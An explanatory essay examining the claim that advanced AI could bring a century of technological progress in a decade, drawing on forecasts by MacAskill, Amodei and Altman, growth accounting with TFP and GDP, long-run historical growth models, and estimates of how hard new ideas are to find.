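# A century of technological progress in a decade: the case for accelerated growth after advanced AI

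## The claim, and how a century of progress is measured

Some philosophers, economists and AI developers expect that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, the world will make about a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Their argument draws on growth economics, which mostly attributes long-run increases in wealth to better technology, and better technology to research. Until now the amount of research has depended on the number of people trained to do it, which grows by a few per cent a year. Software that did the same work would not have that limit, because anyone with enough computers could run more copies of it. Sceptics can accept these points and still doubt that progress would speed up tenfold, because research also needs experiments and equipment, and people take time to adopt what researchers find.

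### Three versions of the claim

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the most detailed version of the claim. They argue that advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The decade they model starts at parity, when AI systems together contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. Their claim is about technology as a whole, which they define broadly to include engineering feats, scientific breakthroughs and "other intellectual advances". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said AI might easily exceed a century of progress, and thought "many centuries, or even 1,000 years in a decade" possible.

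Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had made a narrower forecast about biology and medicine in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and calls this the "compressed 21st century". *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blog post from the same month, reproduces the passage. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay, lists some of the advances Amodei hopes for: preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and eliminating most cancers.

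Amodei's essay is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up, so the objection must be to the short period rather than the rate. Amodei believes some steps in biology take a fixed time however much thought goes into them. A few of these in a row would use up a year, while a decade would leave room for several rounds.

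Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went past that limit in a podcast interview released on 6 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026), he said that one year of AI-assisted science could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, with teams of up to 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) working on hard problems in parallel, and computing power as the bottleneck. His words are less definite as quoted in Sanders (2026), *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He said it was "hard to have a strong intuition" about the abilities and speed of models much smarter than people, and left open whether the right figure was "a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". In the Chinese translation of the conversation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), the interviewer is the first to mention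 a thousand years of invention in one year, in a question. So the range is probably better read as an expression of uncertainty than as a forecast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim requires an average tenfold speed-up across all technology, Amodei's requires a roughly tenfold speed-up in one group of sciences, and Altman's ranges from a hundredfold to a thousandfold. Evidence for MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim therefore doesn't necessarily support Altman's.

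### Discoveries, technology and output

They also differ in whether a century of progress means a century of discoveries, of technology in the economist's sense, or of economic output.

Progress can mean discoveries, which are new knowledge such as a proof, a molecule that blocks a virus, or a design for a chip. This is the most natural reading of Altman's remark and of most of Amodei's. But discoveries have no unit of measurement. To say that a field has advanced by fifty years, we have to estimate what its researchers would have found in fifty years without AI, and experts in the same field will give different estimates.

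Economists measure the level of technology using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. If a bakery uses the same flour, ovens and working hours as last year and bakes 2 per cent more bread, its TFP has risen by 2 per cent. Economists can't observe TFP directly for a whole economy, so they estimate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of labour and capital (machines, buildings and so on), each weighted by its share of costs. If output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent with a weight of one third, and labour by 1 per cent with a weight of two thirds, the inputs account for 1.67 percentage points of growth and TFP for the remaining 1.33. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management and measurement error.

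Economists measure output as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. They correct it for price changes when they compare years. GDP divided by population is a rough measure of income per person. GDP can grow without new technology if there are more workers or machines.

Over long periods the three have risen together, and people who forecast an acceleration often switch between them without saying so. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that scientific progress "is the biggest driver of overall progress". That may well be true of the past century, but a hundred years of scientific progress in one year wouldn't necessarily bring a hundred years of progress in anything else.

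MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a century of progress by listing discoveries, from quantum theory to the internet, but they use total factor productivity (TFP) in their calculations. They define a century of progress as what would happen if technology kept improving at its normal rate for a hundred years, with the number of human researchers growing by about 4 per cent a year. In their model, that normal rate is TFP growth of 1.25 per cent a year.

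### The arithmetic

Growth compounds, so a century at 1.25 per cent a year multiplies technology by 1.0125 to the power of 100, which is about 3.5. To get the same multiple in ten years, each new year has to do the work of ten old ones. If g is the old yearly rate and G the new one, then

G = (1 + g)^10 − 1

and for TFP the answer is about 13 per cent a year. The same sum for income per head and for world output gives these figures:

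| What grows | Usual growth per year | Multiple after a century | Growth per year to do it in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (TFP) | 1.25% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Income per head | 2% | 7.2 | 22% |
| World output | 3% | 19 | 34% |

The 2 per cent is the economist Matt Clancy's figure for annual growth in GDP per head over the twentieth century. In a passage quoted by Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Clancy calculates that ten years of growth at 20 per cent equal about 90 years at 2 per cent, and notes that ninety years were once enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. Clancy also warns that economists' models leave out things that hardly matter at ordinary growth rates, and that nobody knows which of them would matter at 20 per cent. This warning applies to everything in the right-hand column.

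The last row is close to what economists call explosive growth, which Rinehart, following Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, defines as world GDP growing by 30 per cent a year, ten times the historical rate. So "a century in a decade" is roughly the same claim as "explosive growth" if it refers to world output, and a weaker claim if it refers to TFP.

Income grows faster than TFP because better technology also makes it worth building more machines. In the textbook model, if capital earns a third of all income, income per head grows one and a half times as fast as TFP in the long run. TFP growth of 1.25 per cent would therefore produce income growth of about 1.9 per cent, which is close to Clancy's figure. But the extra machines take time to build, so if a century's worth of TFP growth arrived in ten years, the matching growth in income could take longer.

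TFP is an average over the whole economy, so its 3.5-fold rise may seem small for a century that began before penicillin and ended with the internet. The number of transistors on a chip grew a millionfold in about forty years, but most of the economy consists of other goods and services, and some of these, such as haircuts, take about as long to produce as they ever did. TFP also measures new goods poorly, since they have no earlier price for comparison.

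Altman's upper figure is a claim about discoveries. Read as a claim about TFP, it would mean fitting a thousand years of growth at 1.25 per cent a year into one year, which would multiply technology by about 250,000. The same workers, machines and materials would have to produce about 250,000 times as much within a year. Altman clearly doesn't expect this, since Sanders reports that he said "GDP may go down" in the same interview.

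### The last century in ten years

To convey what such a decade would be like to live through, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. On this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925 and the first moon landing is in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and there is a working bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts around seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent states with new constitutions within a year.

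In the thought experiment, technology moves at ten times its old pace while people still think, learn and argue at their usual speed. This difference in pace is what matters; if everything had sped up equally, the same history would have run faster and nobody living through it would have noticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that speeding up technology alone is the same as keeping it at its old speed and slowing people down. In their second version, the century takes its normal hundred years, but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

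The main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. At ten times the speed, the thirteen days of the crisis would shrink to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the American side had had to decide within twenty-four hours, it would have taken a quite different and far riskier course. Institutions also have routine fixed delays. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, a rule that may have held up the first Covid vaccine. If technology advanced ten times as fast, those 15 days would contain as much progress as five months do now.

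None of this is evidence that the acceleration will happen, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't offer it as such. The picture is also flawed, because the discoveries of the last century depended on things that take time. The atomic bomb depended on a war and enormous factories, and the moon landing on a decade of government budgets. Not all of these could have sped up enough, so a real compressed century would contain a different mix of technologies from the original. MacAskill makes the same point to 80,000 Hours, saying that regulation, slow experiments and the need to build large equipment such as the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would hold some sciences back while others advanced faster.

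### Two hard cases

When fields advance at different rates, it is hard to say whether a century of progress has occurred. For example, over ten years mathematics could advance by a century and medicine by one year.

If we measure progress by counting discoveries, the result depends on how we weight the fields. If mathematics and medical research count equally, the average is about fifty years. If we weight them by the number of people working in each, and there is one mathematician for every ninety-nine medical researchers, the average is two years. The idea of a discovery gives no reason to prefer either weighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse judge progress by the average across fields rather than by the slowest field. They write that even with no progress at all in medicine or high-energy physics, there could still be a century's worth of development if mathematics, computer science, theoretical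 economics and simulation-heavy fields such as computational biology moved fast enough.

That is true of discoveries, given a suitable choice of weights. It fits much less well with their own definition in terms of TFP, which fixes the weights. An improvement raises TFP in proportion to how much of the economy it affects. A theorem that no firm uses adds nothing, and one that leads to better scheduling software adds a little in every firm that runs the software. Health care, by contrast, is a large part of the economy in every rich country. In the imagined decade, TFP might grow no faster than usual. GDP would not surge either, apart from spending on computers to prove the theorems.

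Something close to this case has been happening. In the December 2026 interview, as 凤凰网 translates it, Altman said mathematics was the field that had advanced most that year. He expected big progress in biology and medicine next, but had no strong intuition about how much slower progress would be when the data had to come from the physical world. One result of the progress in mathematics was that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries are important, but their first economic effect is the cost of repairs. Eight technology companies, including the two developers, have brought forward their own switch to new encryption to the first half of 2027. When the work is done, these firms will make what they made before, only more safely. That adds nothing to TFP, though GDP might rise a little because national statisticians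 count much software work as investment.

Suppose that an AI system finds a cure for a common disease, but no patient receives it for ten years. If progress is measured by counting discoveries, it is complete as soon as the cure is found. TFP doesn't change during the decade, because nobody is producing anything in a better way. GDP rises slightly, but only because it includes what companies spend on trials. Altman gave a milder example, according to EconoTimes, saying that a drug candidate AI finds within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval.

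After the ten years, GDP could rise or fall. Patients who recover do more at work, which raises output. But if a cheap pill replaces years of hospital treatment, the economy produces less hospital treatment, and GDP can fall even though everyone is better off. Altman made a similar point when he said GDP might go down. He expects AI to lower prices on a large scale and improve the quality of life, and his example was an end to the common cold. The worry about GDP is fair, but it makes his version of the claim hard to check. A forecast compatible with both rising and falling GDP has to be tested by some other measure, and there is no agreed measure for discoveries.

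### The argument in steps

Research effort is the total useful research that people and AI systems do in a year, measured in human-researcher equivalents. A group of AI systems counts as 50,000 researchers if it contributes as much as 50,000 people working remotely would. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world has roughly ten million human researchers.

Parity is the point at which AI contributes as much as a second ten million people would. They also describe it as the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all of the thinking that research requires, which is a slightly different condition. AI systems could conceivably contribute as much as ten million people by being superb at half the tasks and useless at the rest. Humans would then still have to do the rest, and adding more AI would soon stop helping.

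How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the proportions of two inputs change when their relative price changes by one per cent. What matters most is whether it is above or below 1. Below 1 each input is essential, and the scarce one limits the total. Take research that needs thinking (T) and experiments (E) in equal weight, and use the standard formula

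results = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity = 1/(1 − ρ)

If thinking (T) and experiments (E) both start at 1, and thinking then increases 1,000-fold while experiments stay the same, an elasticity of 2 raises results to about 266 times their starting level. With an elasticity of 0.5, results not quite double, and more thinking can never push them past double. Much of the disagreement about the claim is over which of these cases better describes research.

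The argument itself has five premises.

1. AI reaches parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in 2025, thought this likely within two decades and possible well within one.

2. Research effort then grows by orders of magnitude. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, so nearly all of the growth has to come from AI, through more computers and better models. This also assumes that nobody stops it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make their forecast for a path on which developers keep scaling AI up without a collective agreement to slow down. Altman, in the interview with the thousand-year figure, argued for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself.

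3. Progress follows effort, despite diminishing returns. Later discoveries tend to take more work than earlier ones, and people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. Effort therefore has to grow much more than tenfold for progress to go ten times as fast. Economists put a number on this with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and the technology already reached.

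4. Physical and human steps do not cancel the gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and manual work will hold research back, and still judge a century in a decade "more likely than not". If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and these other inputs is well below 1, this is the premise most likely to fail.

5. New technology gets used. A century of discoveries can do without this premise, but a century of TFP or of income cannot. Rinehart, who expects AI to transform the economy without explosive growth, does so largely because businesses often take decades to reorganise around a new technology. How much use is enough depends on why one cares. Many of the dangers that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse, such as new weapons, need only one government to adopt the technology, whereas TFP will grow by 13 per cent a year only if firms all over the economy change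 how they work, and go on changing every year for ten years.

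## What past growth rates suggest about acceleration

World economic growth sped up more than tenfold between the later Middle Ages, when output grew by about 0.1 per cent a year, and the nineteenth century, when it grew by more than 1 per cent a year. People who expect another acceleration treat this as a precedent. Sceptics point instead to income per head in the United States, which has grown at much the same rate since 1870, through every new technology from electric light to the internet.

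### The long record

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economists have to reconstruct it. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplied estimates of how many people were alive by estimates of how much each of them produced. His figures, in constant prices, imply these growth rates:

| Years | Growth of world output per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
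| 1–1000 | 0.06% | 1,070 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 680 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.27% | 260 years |
| 1700–1800 | 0.56% | 120 years |
| 1800–1900 | 1.2% | 60 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9% | 36 years |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 15 years |
| 1970–2000 | 3.4% | 21 years |

Even in the fastest of these periods, growth was far below the 34 per cent a year needed to fit a century of growth in world output into a decade.

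Before 1820, economic growth came mostly from population growth. According to the OECD's *The World Economy*, which presents the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, income per head rose by only about 50 per cent between 1000 and 1820, while population quadrupled. Incomes grew much faster after that. In the United States they have grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, as the growth economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). That is enough to make the average American almost twenty times richer. The growth rate has also been remarkably steady. In a passage that the blog Conversable Economist quotes, Jones lists inventions of the period, including the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and semiconductors, and observes that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

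### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation of the long acceleration is that population growth and invention reinforce each other. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) turns this loop into a simple model. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology twice as fast. He also assumes that technology limited population for most of history. A better plough fed more people, so the population grew until average income returned to its earlier level, and the larger population then had more ideas.

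If p is population and g is each person's inventiveness, then

growth rate of technology = g × p

growth rate of population = 3 × growth rate of technology

The 3 depends on the share of output that landowners would earn. If that share is a third, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, technology that is 1 per cent better eventually supports 3 per cent more people. Combining the two lines gives a population growth rate of 3g × p, which is proportional to the population's size.

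This is much faster than exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same. Here, when the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and the total never passes 200 years. The equation therefore gives an infinite population at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population history and got Friday 13 November 2026, a date Kremer says was presumably given in jest. Population growth has instead slowed since the late 1960s.

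Up to the 1960s, though, the pattern fits rather well. In Kremer's data, the world's population was growing by 0.06 per cent a year in the year 1, when it was 170 million, by 0.33 per cent in 1700, when it was 610 million, and by 2 per cent in 1960, when it was 3 billion. His fitted line adds about half a percentage point to the annual growth rate for every extra billion people.

Kremer also found something like a natural experiment. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, and the last people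 on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of this ranking at 1 in 120 if size made no difference. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also predicts only about a sixth of the Americas' actual population density.

### Why the loop broke

In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration eventually ends because more output stops leading to more people. People can only have children so fast, so once technology improves faster than births can keep up with, income per head starts to rise. For a while, richer people have more surviving children. Beyond a certain income they have fewer, probably in part because schooling lasts longer and parents' time becomes more valuable.

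If ideas get harder to find, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only while the number of people looking for them keeps growing too, and nothing makes it accelerate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this to explain why growth accelerated for ten thousand years, while extra output supported more people, and then settled at a constant rate in the richest countries after families got smaller.

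This explanation may not fit the recent slowdown well. In De Long's figures, world population growth fell only from 1.9 per cent a year in 1950–1970 to 1.8 per cent in 1970–2000, while growth in income per head fell from 2.9 to 1.6 per cent. The direct effect of slower population growth therefore can't explain most of the slowdown after 1970, and supporters of the theory have to appeal to delayed effects or the end of the post-war recovery.

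### Growth modes and a fitted curve

The economist Robin Hanson saw a few sudden changes of pace in the record, where Kremer saw one continuous acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output with three modes of growth, each with a fixed doubling time: 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Farming was about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If another mode arrived with a similar speed-up, the economy would double roughly every one to two weeks. Hanson thought such a change likely within the next century, if faster modes are possible at all.

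This extrapolates from two transitions. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also a problem, because the world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson explained that the change from farming to industry was still under way and would reach its midpoint around 2020. By his equation, world output should then have been growing at about 5.5 per cent a year, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. Part of the discrepancy comes from his data. He used a version of De Long's series that multiplies growth since 1800 by four to allow for new kinds of goods. In that version, output rises 37-fold over the twentieth century, compared with 19-fold without the allowance.

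David Roodman, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, went back to a smooth curve and fitted it with more statistical care. In Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, growth can rise with the size of the economy, but not necessarily in proportion to it. He gives the core of the model in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay by Ben Garfinkel:

growth rate = s × y^B

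Here y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simple model. Any B above 0 leads to infinity, because each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. The time left is

1 / (B × today's growth rate)

Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC. He also let random shocks, such as plagues and wars, affect later growth. He hoped this would make an explosion merely possible, but the model implied that it was practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the same median year, although he accepts that a forecaster who considered population and how much catching up remains would reasonably expect growth to slow to 2.5 per cent or less.

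He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than textbook models suggest, and that something those models leave out will matter. He doesn't believe output will actually become infinite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

The date deserves little weight. The curve reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 only if growth in 2019 was about 6.5 per cent a year, and actual growth was not much more than half that. If we start from 3.7 per cent instead, the same formula gives about 49 years, and only if growth begins accelerating again at once. Roodman himself reports that world output since 1990 has been lower than the model would predict from earlier history, and that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like more than random variation around his curve.

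### Putting AI workers into the loop

The case for a future acceleration doesn't depend on the date, as long as the mechanism is right. Roodman illustrates the mechanism with a worked example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Doubling everything except technology doubles output, since there are now two copies of the same economy. Doubling technology as well quadruples output. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each of the four inputs rises from 2 units to 6. Tripling technology along with the other inputs multiplies output by nine, from 4 units to 36.

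The example works only if labour grows along with output, and in rich countries it no longer does. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI which could replace human workers would change this. Firms could spend their income on computers, run more AI workers on them and assign some of those workers to research. Higher output would again lead to more researchers, and much faster than before. World population never grew by much more than 2 per cent a year, and factories can make computers faster than families can raise children.

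Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the same theory explains both the ancient acceleration and the steadiness of modern growth, and that it predicts explosive growth once workers can be built, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. They call this moderately strong evidence. They also accept that historians and economists who think institutions matter more than population size may be right, in which case a billion extra workers of any kind might raise growth less than the theory implies.

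### Bad data and a single jump

The theory's support from ancient history depends on population estimates that may be close to worthless. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel concluded that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long used the same data as Kremer, and Hanson mostly used De Long's, so the agreement between their models is weaker evidence than it seems. De Long noted that other authorities' population estimates were close to the ones he used, but added that this didn't make them correct.

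Income estimates are no more reliable. De Long inferred incomes before 1820 from population growth, based on how the two were related in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Maddison sometimes simply assumed a number, such as 400 dollars a head for Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 1500, 1600 and 1700, as a review of *The World Economy* points out. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, still draws on Maddison's work. His estimate of world output in the year 1, given as 103 billion dollars in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), is about 50% larger than De Long's 69 billion. Over the next thousand years, Maddison estimates that population grew by a sixth and income per head did not grow, while De Long estimates that output nearly doubled. Any acceleration between the ancient and medieval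 worlds would be smaller than the disagreement between these estimates.

Garfinkel thinks a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of steady acceleration. He found the better archaeological data weakly at odds with Kremer's pattern, and he suspects that Kremer overstates the role of invention in early growth. If the jump was a one-off, it shows that growth rates can rise a lot but is no reason to expect another rise.

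In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, conceded that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But he argued that a series of separate growth modes fits the period since 1500 badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers than a single curve and so should fit better. That period has the best data, and growth kept accelerating for most of it. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth rises in strict proportion to size (B = 1), when any B above 0 also implies accelerating growth. But he was open to the idea that growth comes in bursts, and thought there was a significant chance that the bursts are all in the past.

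The exchange leaves neither side with much evidence from before 1500. Everyone accepts that growth accelerated over the following four and a half centuries. It has slowed since about 1970, and the smooth curve fits that slowdown poorly.

Some sceptics doubt that modern growth is exponential. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that TFP rises by roughly the same amount each year rather than the same percentage. On his reading, the yearly increase in the United States has changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. If he is right, AI could bring the next change. TFP would rise by a larger amount each year, and the percentage growth rate would jump and then gradually fall.

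### A hundred million times more computing power

Jones cites the historical fact that is hardest for the optimists to explain. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, which means computing power doubled about every two years for half a century. American income per head grew by 2 per cent a year over the same fifty years, a factor of 2.7. An economist in 1970 who knew only how much computing would improve would surely have forecast faster income growth.

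The obvious reply is that computers took over only the arithmetic in research, and people still had to choose what to calculate and decide what the answer meant. In Kremer's terms, computers made each researcher somewhat more productive but did not increase the number of people having ideas. Jones gives much the same explanation. A person still has to decide which hypothesis to test, and slow tasks of this kind (the weak links) hold back the rest. He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth once nearly all of those tasks are automated.

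The reply is right, but it requires AI that can do almost all of a researcher's work. Earlier inventions also automated parts of research, as Jones notes, and the growth rate didn't change. AI that did most of a researcher's work and left the rest to people might not change it either.

The steady 2 per cent is also compatible with a large contribution from computers. Conversable Economist suggests that all the inventions since 1870 may have been needed just to keep growth at its usual rate. Without computers, American growth after 1970 might have fallen well below 2 per cent, though there is no way to test this.

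### What growth at 10 per cent looked like

Whole economies have grown much faster than 2 per cent a year for decades at a time. Japan's output grew by more than 9 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and China's by about 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1980. At 10 per cent a year, an economy doubles in about seven years and grows 17-fold in thirty. Shenzhen grew from a border county of a few hundred thousand people in 1980 to a city of ten million by 2010.

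East Asia's growth shows that people can build factories, learn new trades and move to cities several times faster than they do in rich countries, which counts against the idea that human habits limit every economy to growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year. But that growth was still well short of the 22 per cent a year by which income per head would have to rise to fit a century of progress into a decade. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that growth of 30 per cent would be unprecedented even for a country catching up. Much of East Asia's growth came from adding machines and moving farm workers into industry, so total factor productivity grew more slowly than output.

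These countries were mostly adopting technology that already existed. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere. A Korean firm building its first steelworks in 1970 could buy a design that worked, hire engineers who had built one before and skip the failed attempts of the previous century. It could also see from Japan's example that the investment would be profitable. As a country gets closer to the best existing technology, it has less left to copy and its growth slows, as Japan's did in the 1970s and China's has since about 2010.

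AI research might put every country in something like Korea's position, with a stock of designs growing faster than anyone could use them. But the designs Korea adopted had already been used for decades in other countries' factories. A new design from an AI system would be untested, so somebody would have to build the first one and find out what was wrong with it.

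## How research effort turns into technological progress

Countries that are catching up can use designs that already work, but the richest countries have to fund research into new ones. They have funded far more research over the decades without technology improving any faster. The argument for a century of progress in ten years therefore needs an estimate of how much extra research effort that pace would take.

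### The equation

MacAskill and Moorhouse take their estimate from a standard idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which they measure as TFP, and S is research effort. The constant α (alpha) covers everything else that makes research more or less productive, such as the quality of universities.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ were 1, twice the research effort would produce twice the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so doubling the effort speeds progress up by only 68 per cent, and a hundredfold increase speeds it up about thirtyfold. The most obvious reason progress rises less than effort is duplication. In principle, λ could be above 1. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, note that this would mean researchers help each other more than they get in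 each other's way.

The exponent β describes the fishing-out effect. If it is above zero, the same research effort produces slower growth as technology gets better, presumably because people find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 2.4, which means that once technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes about nine times as much effort.

Economists haven't always included this effect. In Paul Romer's influential 1990 model, β is effectively zero, and growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) recall in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Romer saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out. But contrary to his model's prediction, the number of researchers in the United States rose enormously while growth stayed about the same. Charles Jones proposed the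 version with β in 1995 to fit this fact. Trammell and Korinek also conclude from the history that β is positive. If it had been zero, growth would have kept rising with the number of researchers, and if it had been negative, growth would have accelerated even with a fixed number of them.

The equation also explains how growth can be steady while effort rises. Call the growth rate of effort g_S and the growth rate of technology g_A. Each year more effort raises the rate of progress by λ × g_S, and harder ideas lower it by β × g_A. Growth is steady when the two cancel:

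g_A = λ × g_S / β = 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25%

If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 1.25 per cent, the normal rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model. The balance between research effort and technology is stable because, if technology gets ahead, new ideas are harder to find than usual and TFP growth slows until effort catches up.

Long-run technological growth therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, while the amount of effort affects only the level that technology reaches. If effort doubled at parity and then went back to growing at 4 per cent a year, technology would end up about 24 per cent better than it would have been without the doubling. That gain equals about 17 years of ordinary progress and would take decades to arrive. For a century of progress to happen in a decade, nearly all of it would have to come from what AI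 adds after parity.

### How much harder ideas have become

The value of β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. Most industries don't have good head counts, so the paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers. If a laboratory's budget and salaries both double over twenty years, it can hire as many people as before, so its research effort counts as unchanged.

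Bloom and colleagues find that research effort in the American economy as a whole grew by 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2015. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it increased roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed about the same. If λ is 1, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of technology, which Bloom and colleagues calculate as 3.1. If λ is 0.75, some of the apparent difficulty comes from researchers duplicating each other's work, and β falls to 2.4. The 0.75 is an assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is some evidence that λ is above 0.5, but that it is hard to measure.

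The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Bloom and colleagues calculate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The estimate of β for chips is still only about 0.2, because β measures the growth in effort relative to the progress made. Chip density doubled about twenty times over that period, while research effort doubled a little over four times.

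In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom and colleagues count the new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year from 1970. The number shows very little trend, although research effort rose ninefold. New drugs per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of five by 2014. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a simple count treats a cure and a marginal improvement alike.

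The estimates for crops vary even more. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research productivity fell on nearly every measure, though it rose on one of the two for cotton. For corn, β is at least 3.7 on every measure used and above 6 on some. The economy-wide β of 2.4 therefore covers fields in which ideas become harder to find at very different rates. Progress could be faster than that figure implies if AI did most of its research in fields that resemble chips, and would be slower if it worked mostly on problems that resemble corn.

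The choice of wages is one weakness in the method. More people go to university now than in 1930, so the average graduate may be less able. If so, average pay has risen more slowly than pay for a fixed level of ability, and the method overstates the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with a wage that rises one percentage point a year faster, and then with GDP per person in place of wages. For the whole economy, β fell from 3.1 to 2.5 and 2.6 respectively. Research productivity still fell by more than 4 per cent a year in both cases.

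### Objections to the measurement

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a blog post about the paper, accepted that ideas are getting harder to find on Bloom and colleagues' measure, percentage growth per researcher, but asked why that should be the benchmark. If a hundred researchers add one unit to the level of technology every year, they produce 2 per cent growth when the level is 50 and 1 per cent when it is 100. By this measure, their research productivity has halved, though they discover as much each year as before.

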